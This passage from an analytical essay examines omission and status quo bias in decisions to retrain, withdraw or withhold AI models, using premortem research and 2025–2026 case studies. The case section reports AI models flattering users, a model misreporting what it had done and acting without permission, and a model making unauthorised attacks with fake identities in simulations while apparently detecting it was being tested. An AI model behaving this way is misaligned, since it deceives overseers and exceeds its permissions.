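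At the end of the double test, these staff would refuse to retrain the model to its earlier rate after the fault because that would be another change, not because they think 50% is the better rate. The team shouldn't count their refusal as support for lowering the rate.

Someone may be able to defend keeping the present model without showing that it has interests. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Under one theory discussed there, people can reasonably favour valuable things that already exist, even over slightly better substitutes. Many people feel this way about old buildings, and some users feel it about particular models. This is a stronger argument against deleting a model's weights than against retraining it, since a company that retrains a model can keep a copy of the old version. The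 preference could reasonably outweigh a small improvement in style, but it could hardly outweigh 150,000 harmful answers a month.

### Experiments that reverse the starting point

The closest experimental evidence concerns the experience machine, an imaginary device that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It could give people any experiences they wanted, and they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect to it, and many philosophers took this as evidence that people value reality as well as pleasure. Others suspected that people would refuse just because they prefer the life they already have.

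Felipe De Brigard tested this suspicion in 2010 by reversing the starting point. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, only 13% chose reality. In a separate survey of Nozick's original scenario, 84% did.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the starting point. The 13% is 3 out of 24 students, all of whom were offered a real life worse than the simulated one. When De Brigard made the real life different but not worse, 59% of students chose to stay in the machine, which still suggests some attachment to the familiar. De Brigard (2025) still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and dislike of risk may influence the choice.

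Dan Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2011) that status quo bias was the best explanation for refusing the machine. He then tried to remove the bias in a study for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), giving each first-year student one of seven scenarios. In one, students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, so neither option was the status quo. Of these students, 55% chose the machine. Weijers also tested Nozick's original wording, which produced the 84% figure, and about 16% chose the machine.

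Most of this difference seems to have come from other changes, such as choosing for a stranger instead of oneself. To isolate the effect of the starting point, Weijers compared two versions of the stranger scenario in an earlier sample. When the stranger had spent half his life in the machine, 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended it, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when he had not. The 12-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and Weijers's later experiment does not appear to have reproduced it (p = 0.457). Status quo bias may affect these choices, but its effect is probably much smaller than the contrast between 84% and 13% suggests.

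Some of the remaining preference for the status quo may not be a bias. Basil Smith pointed out that people who left De Brigard's machine would lose everyone they knew, and his experiments indicated that this loss could explain a good part of the result. *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey, takes up his suggestion that keeping existing relationships is a rational reason to stay. Users who have grown attached to an AI model could have the same reason to keep it. A team that reverses the starting point should therefore check whether it has also changed what people would lose.

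Of the people in Weijers's study who refused to connect to the machine, 34% appeared to reject part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a 2018 study by Guido Löhr found professional philosophers no better than other people at accepting the scenario's terms, and only slightly more consistent in their answers to different versions. Engineers asked to imagine a fault that is certain to pass may likewise answer as if it might not, so the organiser should ask them to state their assumptions along with their answers.

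These experiments reverse the starting point, so they are closer to the double test than to the simple one. Each of Weijers's students answered only one version, so his results can show a bias in a group but not whether considering both versions would have corrected it. No study appears to have tested either form of the reversal test in an organisation, or measured whether it leads to better decisions.

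A company could first have reviewers write down their view of a proposed change, then answer the question about the opposite change, then give their view again. Bostrom and Ord would treat a changed view as a sign that the first one was biased, but some reviewers will change theirs only to appear consistent. To find out whether the second views were better, the company would have to compare both sets with what happened after the model was retrained, and it would need many more decisions than most teams make in a year.

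## Premortems on withdrawing and on keeping a model

A premortem, in which people imagine that a decision has failed and write down why, suits a choice between keeping and withdrawing a model better than the reversal test does. But people normally hold premortems on proposals to do something new. If a company holds one only on withdrawing or retraining a model, it gathers reasons against acting and none against leaving the model alone, which can strengthen omission bias. The company can avoid this by having everyone imagine both that acting failed and that leaving the model alone failed, although nobody appears to have tested that version.

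### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to help project teams find risks before they start. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
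4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, people assume the plan has failed and explain why, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. Because finding fault is the task, doubters can speak without seeming disloyal. Klein describes a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on field laptops. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

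EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) adds practical details from contractors at American nuclear sites. It suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Participants write down risks in silence, which can take 20 minutes, and stop when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing at once. The whole team then proposes a remedy for each risk, and each member marks the three risks that worry them most. A session takes about three hours.

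### Why a premortem on one option favours inaction

Klein wanted to restrain people who were too attached to their plans. A team that is reluctant to retrain its model has the opposite problem. If it runs a premortem only on retraining, it might list 20 sound reasons why retraining could fail without examining how keeping the present model could fail.

Jim Miller and Todd Rosenblum, who held premortems on American defence strategies, saw how opponents of a plan could exploit a list of its possible problems. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017), they imagine an official telling the defence secretary that a strategy must be flawed because the group found a dozen major problems within an hour. They also warn that participants may weaken or delay a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk, so they held their sessions quietly and kept no written record. An AI company that wants to check its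 forecasts later needs a record, so it would do better to produce an equally critical list of problems with the alternative.

The standard premortem tends to make organisations more averse to risk, according to Briefly's *Double-Barreled Pre-Mortems*, a summary of a *Psychology Today* article. Klein now teaches a variation that addresses this problem, a "Double-Barreled approach for balancing risk and inaction", in his online course, ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortems*.

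### Writing two failure stories

In a two-sided premortem on the running example, each person receives two statements. One is "It is a year from now. We retrained the model, and it was a disaster." The other is "It is a year from now. We left the model alone, and it was a disaster." They explain each failure on a separate sheet. If the proposal is to withdraw the model, only the first statement changes.

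Everyone should write both stories, alone and for the same length of time. If the supporters of retraining wrote only about keeping the model and the opponents only about retraining it, each side would rehearse its own case. Half the group should begin with each story, because people may have fewer ideas left for the second. A manager known to favour one option should be the first to read out reasons against it, to show the others that they can criticise it too.

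The story about keeping the model is harder to write. A failed retraining has a date and an obvious cause, while leaving the model alone produces 300,000 bad answers a month that look much like the previous month's. The organiser should ask for a specific event, such as a clinic discovering that the model had given hundreds of its patients the same wrong dose. Even then, the list of ways retraining could fail may be longer because those failures are easier to picture, so the team shouldn't decide by counting reasons.

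The website Farnam Street describes another two-sided premortem, in which half the group imagines that a decision was a disaster and the other half imagines that it was a great success. This produces reasons for and against acting, but both halves consider the same action, so nobody has to imagine what happens if the company does nothing.

An imagined success may also be too weak to balance an imagined failure. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students judge a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, a large difference). The group that imagined success did not differ from the group that did the unrelated task, but with fewer than 20 students in a typical group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest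 effect.

### Turning reasons into changes, warning signs and probabilities

The team can use a reason to change the plan so that the failure is less likely, to choose a measurement that would reveal the failure early, or to correct an estimate in the comparison of the options. Here are some reasons staff might write about the hypothetical health model.

| Imagined failure | Reason | What the team does |
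|---|---|---|
| Retrained | The grader rewarded answers that clinicians would have rejected | Has clinicians read a sample before release |
| Retrained | The model began turning away frightened users | Tracks the share of questions it refuses |
| Retrained | We took three weeks to notice that it had got worse | Recalculates with a later rollback |
| Left alone | It gave the same dangerous dose to thousands of people | Corrects that answer now through the system prompt |
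| Left alone | We kept postponing the retraining | Sets a date and names who must decide |
| Left alone | Users started asking about a new drug it knew little about | Checks whether retraining would help |

Like the triggers for retraining and rollback, each warning sign needs a threshold set in advance. If the current model refuses 4% of questions, for example, the team could agree to investigate when the retrained model refuses more than 6%.

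The possibility of slow detection changes the calculation only slightly. If the team rolls back a failed retraining after three weeks instead of one, the failure produces 525,000 harmful answers in a four-week month instead of 375,000. The expected number of harmful answers from retraining rises from 127,500 to 142,500, which is still less than half the number expected from leaving the model alone. This reason therefore has little effect on the decision, even if it is true and alarming.

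The reason about the new drug may have no effect on the choice. Suppose questions about the drug would add 200,000 harmful answers a month whichever version was running. Leaving the model alone would then produce 500,000 and retraining an expected 350,000, so retraining would still prevent 150,000. If retraining could teach the model about the drug, the reason would favour retraining. The team should check every reason this way, because people asked why one option failed will often name a cause that would damage the other option just as much.

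Turning a list of reasons into a probability is riskier. EFCOG's premortems produced an average of 32 risks each. Suppose a team lists 32 independent ways for retraining to backfire and gives each a 2% chance. Together, these imply a 48% chance that at least one will happen, which is above the 40% at which retraining stops being worthwhile. For the combined chance to match the engineers' 10%, the average risk would need a chance of about 0.3%, and few people can tell 0.3% from 2% by intuition. It is safer to start from the failure rate in comparable past cases and change it only for a reason that those cases do not already reflect.

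Scoring the reasons can also mislead. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* recommends scoring each scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and again for impact, adding the two scores, and discarding anything outside the team's control. A near-certain nuisance that scores 10 for likelihood and 1 for impact then ranks above a failure that scores 5 on both. Multiplying the probability by the expected number of harmful answers avoids this. Discarding uncontrollable causes makes sense when improving a plan, but not when choosing between options, because a cause that nobody can control may still make one option worse.

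If the proposal is to withdraw the model, the most important reason for failure may be that users would move to a worse product. Suppose the company's successor model gives harmful answers in 1% of conversations, but some users move to another company's product that does so in 6%. Withdrawal is better than leaving the model alone if fewer than 40% of conversations go to the other product, but better than retraining only if fewer than 10% do. The team could estimate that share by surveying users or by withdrawing the model from a small group as a trial.

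A premortem on withdrawal can also draw on *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), which argues that an AI system leaves effects behind in the organisations that used it. Staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves, old procedures may still follow the system's categories, and its errors may remain in the records. A clinic that relied on the hypothetical model might therefore struggle after losing it. The evidence is thin, since Frimpong argues from two cases and acknowledges that nobody has documented such effects in one of them, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool.

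His other case is the Dutch tax authority's fraud algorithm. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after it had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. But the harm came from using the algorithm, not from withdrawing it, so a two-sided premortem should include it in the story about keeping a model too long. Lost skill belongs in both stories, because each extra year of use may make the eventual withdrawal harder.

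Staff who worry about the model's welfare can also write two stories. In one, the company retrains the model and later concludes that retraining damaged preferences that mattered. In the other, it keeps the model in service and later concludes that the work was bad for the model. The first story is a reason to save the old weights and interview the model before retraining, and the second is a reason to look for signs that particular uses trouble it. Being able to imagine these stories is not evidence that the model has interests, so the team shouldn't use them to estimate how likely that is.

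### What the experiments measured

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein misreported this in the best-known figure about premortems, writing that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. If a team lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the extra three may not be real dangers.

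The mistake also appears in *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which repeats it as advice to developers, and in EFCOG, which cites a gain of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later measured confidence by having 178 students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, one group held a premortem, while the others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or served as a control group. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A team that votes after hearing reasons the plan might fail but before discussing remedies will therefore vote when its confidence is lowest. Nobody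 carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring accuracy in a 2016 study. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems (51 people) or brainstorming (50). Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan.

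The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against unexpected problems that had occurred. The premortem teams identified more of them. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests. The study is the best evidence that a premortem helps people find real risks, although it comes from roughly 20 teams working on one case. The teams considered only the risks of changing the torpedo, not how keeping the old fuse might fail.

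Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) also found that premortems had an advantage over brainstorming when 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for possible fraud. Dickinson reports that the auditors who used a premortem identified more risks, and of higher quality. But an auditor's job is to find problems, while an AI team must also decide whether the problems are serious enough to prevent a change.

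Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out a plan. Fifty-two army cadets in teams completed six timed field exercises, three with a premortem and three with the usual military way of checking a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. In a follow-up experiment with 72 people, a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than imagining the worst case, but in another with 82 people, it produced more reasons. The cadets had already been ordered to act, so the exercises could not show whether a premortem makes people more or less willing to act.

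### Lower confidence without more action

The largest set of studies suggests that a premortem can change how people feel about a plan without changing what they do. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people online. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some explained an imagined failure. Depending on the study, others explained an imagined success or an outcome that could be good or bad, or were given nothing to explain.

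Imagining failure reduced confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of the failure on causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The groups did not differ in whether they acted to improve their results, for instance by doing research or updating a prediction. Gandhi and colleagues published a version in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings, but no full journal article appears to have followed.

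Blaming outside causes could undermine either premortem. Staff might write that the retrained model failed because users asked strange questions, or that the old one caused harm because users ignored its warnings. The organiser can ask what the company could have noticed or prepared for in each case. People working in a team may also blame their colleagues. The studies could not show this because participants worked alone on their own goals.

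Real project teams can also identify problems without changing their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members, who held premortems early in a year-long project. Teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overly complicated games, yet few teams simplified theirs. The study had no comparison group, so some teams might have changed even less without the premortem.

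EFCOG's record of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site has a similar limit. The sessions identified 1,232 risks and supplied 313 of the 425 risks (74%) that later appeared in project registers. But the premortem came first, so it got credit for obvious risks that a later review would also have found. The record doesn't show whether the projects went better.

Lower confidence in a change can worsen the decision of a company that is already too reluctant to act. Suppose the hypothetical team has a mild omission bias and treats harm from the retrained model as 1.5 times as bad as harm from the present one. At the engineers' 10% chance of failure, it still retrains, because it weighs the expected 150,000 harmful answers as if they were 225,000, which is fewer than the present model's 300,000. But the bias lowers the team's break-even chance of failure from 40% to 20%. If a premortem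 on retraining raises its estimate to 25%, the team will keep the present model, even though retraining would still prevent an expected 75,000 harmful answers a month.

The lower confidence might also be justified. If the true chance of failure is 45%, a premortem that leads the team not to retrain has prevented a mistake. The experiments on confidence can't distinguish these cases, because a fall in confidence is an improvement only if the team was overconfident.

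A second story could offset the effect by lowering confidence in the present model too. If it raised the team's estimate for leaving the model alone from 300,000 harmful answers to 350,000, the team in the example would retrain, because an expected 225,000 would feel like 337,500, which is less than 350,000. But this would depend on luck, because nobody can make the two stories shift the estimates by the right amounts. A premortem only on keeping the model would be no better. It might push a reluctant team towards retraining, but it could also push a team that already wants to free up its machines into withdrawing a good model.

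Warning signs and changes to the plan are useful even if the estimates are poor, so the team should make sure it acts on them. Before the vote, the decision-maker can write down which remedies the company will adopt under each option, who will carry them out and by when. A remedy that helps under both options, such as correcting the dangerous dose through the system prompt, needn't wait for the vote.

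No published experiment appears to have tested a premortem on both acting and not acting with human decision-makers. In a related test with language models, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model predict which factual questions would divide a set of AI forecasts about the same event. For events such as a possible airline bankruptcy, they used 11 prompts, one of them a premortem run in both directions. The predicted questions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. This is a reason not to treat an AI system's list of possible failures as complete, but it does not show how well the premortem itself works, because the result combines all the prompts and the model had not seen the evidence that the forecasts used.

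Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a premortem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* as one of several tests of whether an executive understands an AI system well enough to approve its deployment. They have not yet tried the tests on anyone. The same idea could apply to withdrawal. An executive who can explain in detail how withdrawing a model might fail, but cannot say anything specific about how keeping it might fail, probably does not understand both options.

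## How developers have decided in recent cases

Company statements and press investigations give enough detail to reconstruct six decisions about particular models in 2025 and 2026. No developer has reported using a sunset date, a reference class, framing inversion, the reversal test or a premortem in any of them. But companies publish little about their internal meetings, so a developer may have used one of these techniques without reporting it.

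### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI had doubts about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the choice in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the answers of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too flattering and too inclined to prolong conversations.

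OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh good figures against the impressions of a few experts. It went with the figures and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. The figures were also less independent than they looked, because the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training and used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. In its first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

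Omission bias would have favoured holding HH back, because an update stays unreleased until somebody approves it. After the release, it would have favoured leaving HH in service. OpenAI acted both times, first releasing HH and then withdrawing it. It decided on the rollback two days after completing the release, and the earlier version was back about two days after that. The one-week rollback in the running example is therefore realistic for a failure this obvious. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had overseen the update, but the published accounts don't make clear who ordered its removal.

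A milder form of the same fault lasted much longer. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

That is a legitimate reason, but status quo bias could have produced the same choice, since the previous week's version is the obvious one to return to. OpenAI had no measure of flattery, so it could hardly have weighed the gains against the flattery. A team planning a rollback should therefore compare at least two earlier versions on the fault that prompted the rollback.

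### The two removals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the release notes, which gave no notice period and said that old conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Turley said the aim was to make ChatGPT simpler to use, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

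Altman later told reporters that OpenAI had assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered how attached some users were to the old model (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*). OpenAI could have checked this assumption by first removing GPT-4o for a small group of users, similar to how it tries out updates.

After users complained, Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers, and by 12 August they all had it. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Turley made a similar commitment in an interview with The Verge, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. In under a week, the company had gone from giving no notice to publicly promising it, and paying users again kept the model by default.

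OpenAI already knew of a safety problem when it restored GPT-4o. In a post the week before, which Willison quotes, the company conceded that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In late September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* recounts. This was a partial remedy, like the change to the system prompt in April.

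At a public question-and-answer session in late October, Altman said the model had been harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model and did so 15 days later. Business customers could use it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

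OpenAI said publicly that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In internal meetings, officials also said that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced the company to act, though they have an interest in claiming this.

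The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's choice architecture helped produce it. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. Making an old model harder to reach is a reasonable way to wind it down, but its usage afterwards doesn't measure how many people would have preferred it. The Journal estimated that even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

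GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, and OpenAI took another 190 days to remove it for good. Omission bias could explain some of that delay, but so could the time needed to build a replacement that users would accept, or a wish to keep subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

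### Claude Opus 3, January 2026

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, mainly because old models are costly and complex to serve. The model's service would not have ended automatically, so Anthropic had to decide to end it. Its promise of 60 days' notice implies that it had decided by early November 2025.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes two exceptions the company made when it retired the model. All paying users of the Claude app kept access to it, and developers could apply to use it through the API. The company also gave the model a newsletter. In its retirement interview, the model had asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections" outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog and agreed to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. They review each essay before publication but do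 not edit it, and would need a strong reason to refuse one.

Anthropic therefore only partly withdrew Opus 3. The retirement mainly affected developers, who lost automatic access.

The evidence for the exceptions was largely qualitative. Anthropic cites the model's honesty, emotional sensitivity and distinctive character, which many users and researchers valued. It also says the model was its most aligned when released in March 2024. Anthropic has not published figures on how many people used the model or what continued access costs, and it has not promised to make the same exceptions for other models.

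The model's preferences seem to have mattered most for the newsletter. In the interview it described itself as at peace with its retirement, and Anthropic does not report that it asked to stay available. It did say that any scheme for preserving models should be scalable and fair. Anthropic warns that such answers can depend on the context of the interview and on how much the model trusts the company.

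A retirement interview can supply evidence for the welfare part of a renewal file, although it isn't one of the procedures for correcting bias. It would have been more informative for this purpose if Anthropic had also asked whether the model objected to continued service. The company has published only extracts, so it may have asked this.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The US government prompted the fastest withdrawal. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The company cut off every customer that night.

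CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic argued that a shutdown was the only way to comply, presumably because it could not check its users' nationalities in one evening. It left its other models running, so customers had alternatives.

Only one side of the evidence is public. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a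 method that worked broadly.

Anthropic's main objection was that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling Fable 5, the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any leading developer. But the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

According to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The models had been unavailable for 19 days. During that time the usual default was reversed, because the models would have stayed offline if officials had done nothing.

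The order also affected launches by other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. Officials approved a broad release about 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers now need permission in practice, although the government calls its framework voluntary and hasn't published it. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

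Anthropic was obeying an order, so the case provides little evidence about bias at the company. It shows that a developer can switch off a widely used model within hours. When a withdrawal takes months, the company usually spends that time deciding, preparing a replacement and giving customers notice, all of which it can plan in advance.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model could complete difficult tasks with less help than earlier models and was better at writing. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this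 might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 to reporters. It isn't clear who made the decision, how long they deliberated or what score would have been good enough. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, which is the model before the training that shapes its behaviour. OpenAI gave up less than "scrapped" suggests, because it in effect chose to retrain the model before release.

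OpenAI's response to the April 2025 failure may have made this decision easier. At the time, the company used deception tests mainly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch. After the rollback, it committed to blocking releases over deception and other behavioural problems, even if it could not measure them precisely and trial results looked good. Sixteen months later, it blocked a release partly because of deception. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the written commitment influenced that decision, but it gave staff who had doubts a rule to cite.

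The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came closer to the triggers proposed earlier for retraining and rollback. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work in mid-August because Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. That threshold requires stronger safeguards before release but does not prohibit release. OpenAI released Astra two days later with extra protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

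### Is it easier to withhold a model than to withdraw one?

| Decision | If nobody had acted | Who decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the GPT-4o update | The update stays in service | OpenAI | About four days from full release to restoration |
| Remove GPT-4o in August 2025 | The model stays in ChatGPT | OpenAI | No notice, and a promise to reverse it the next day |
| Remove GPT-4o in February 2026 | The model stays for paying users | OpenAI | 190 days after the first removal, with 15 days' notice |
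| Retire Claude Opus 3 | The model stays in service | Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice under its policy |
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The models stay in service | The US government, with Anthropic choosing how to comply | Hours |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The model stays unreleased | OpenAI | Not public |

At first glance, OpenAI seems to have held the newer of its two Astra models to a higher standard than the older one. It shelved GPT-6.1 on the same day that the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6, which was already in service. In simulations, GPT-6 had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson reports that GPT-6 often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real.

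Keeping GPT-6 while withholding GPT-6.1 can still be consistent. The new model did worse than the old one on both faults OpenAI cited, so users were better off with the old one in those respects. To check for bias, OpenAI would have to ask whether it would launch GPT-6 today, knowing the institute's results, and it could hardly have answered that on the day the results came out.

HH allows a closer comparison because OpenAI decided about the same update before and after release. OpenAI found it harder to withhold the update than to withdraw it, the opposite of the apparent pattern with the Astra models. But the evidence had changed as well as the default, because OpenAI had two days of public complaints by the time of the second decision.

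These cases suggest good reasons for treating the two decisions differently, though they can't isolate the effect of the default. Nobody depends on an unreleased model, and a company that withholds one can change its mind later, as OpenAI did with GPT-6. The August 2025 removal showed how much harder it is to withdraw a model that people rely on. The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights. When OpenAI delayed such a model in July 2025, its researcher Aidan Clark said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

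Withholding a model also becomes harder as its launch approaches. GPT-6.1 would formally have stayed unreleased without approval, but OpenAI had a target month and staff working towards it, so in practice somebody had to intervene to stop the launch. Jackson notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A manager in that position could feel responsible for the consequences of stopping, and omission bias would then favour going ahead.

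### Commercial, safety and welfare reasons

Commercial reasons influenced most of these decisions, but in different directions. Usage figures helped get HH released, and paying customers helped bring GPT-4o back. The cost of serving old models led Anthropic to retire Opus 3. OpenAI had an immediate commercial interest in launching GPT-6.1, so its decision to shelve the model is the best evidence among the six cases that a developer will sometimes put safety first. Its motives may still have been mixed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a serious incident could have cost it more than a delay. Jackson sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the company shelved the model for publicity.

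Safety was the main public reason for shelving GPT-6.1, and national security was the legal basis for the action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Safety was also a reason for the final removal of GPT-4o, although OpenAI did not mention it in the announcement. An outsider who read only the announcement would have attributed the removal to low demand. Anyone who studies such decisions from company statements alone is likely to make similar errors.

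Concern for the model's welfare appears only in the Opus 3 case. That concern changed what happened after retirement, at low cost, but Anthropic still ended general access. OpenAI did not cite model welfare as a reason for or against removing GPT-4o.

### Signs of omission bias, and signs against it

OpenAI's long delay in withdrawing GPT-4o after bringing it back fits omission bias best. Altman said in October 2025 that the model had harmed some users, but keeping it was the default, and OpenAI left it available for more than three further months. The choice of GG in April also fits a preference for the familiar, but status quo bias describes it better than omission bias because restoring GG took work.

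Omission bias, however, would require that OpenAI expected keeping GPT-4o to do more harm than removing it, and kept it anyway. The company has published no such estimate. Removing the model could also do harm, since some users in distress relied on it. OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations in the meantime, so keeping the model was not pure inaction.

Other facts suggest that developers are not generally reluctant to act. OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts, removed it within days, and cut off eight models without notice in August 2025. It seems to have withdrawn those eight too quickly. Its mistake was to overlook what some users would lose, which a retirement floor or a premortem on withdrawal would have addressed. A sunset date would hardly have helped, because the company was already willing to withdraw the models.

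### Hindsight and the choice of cases

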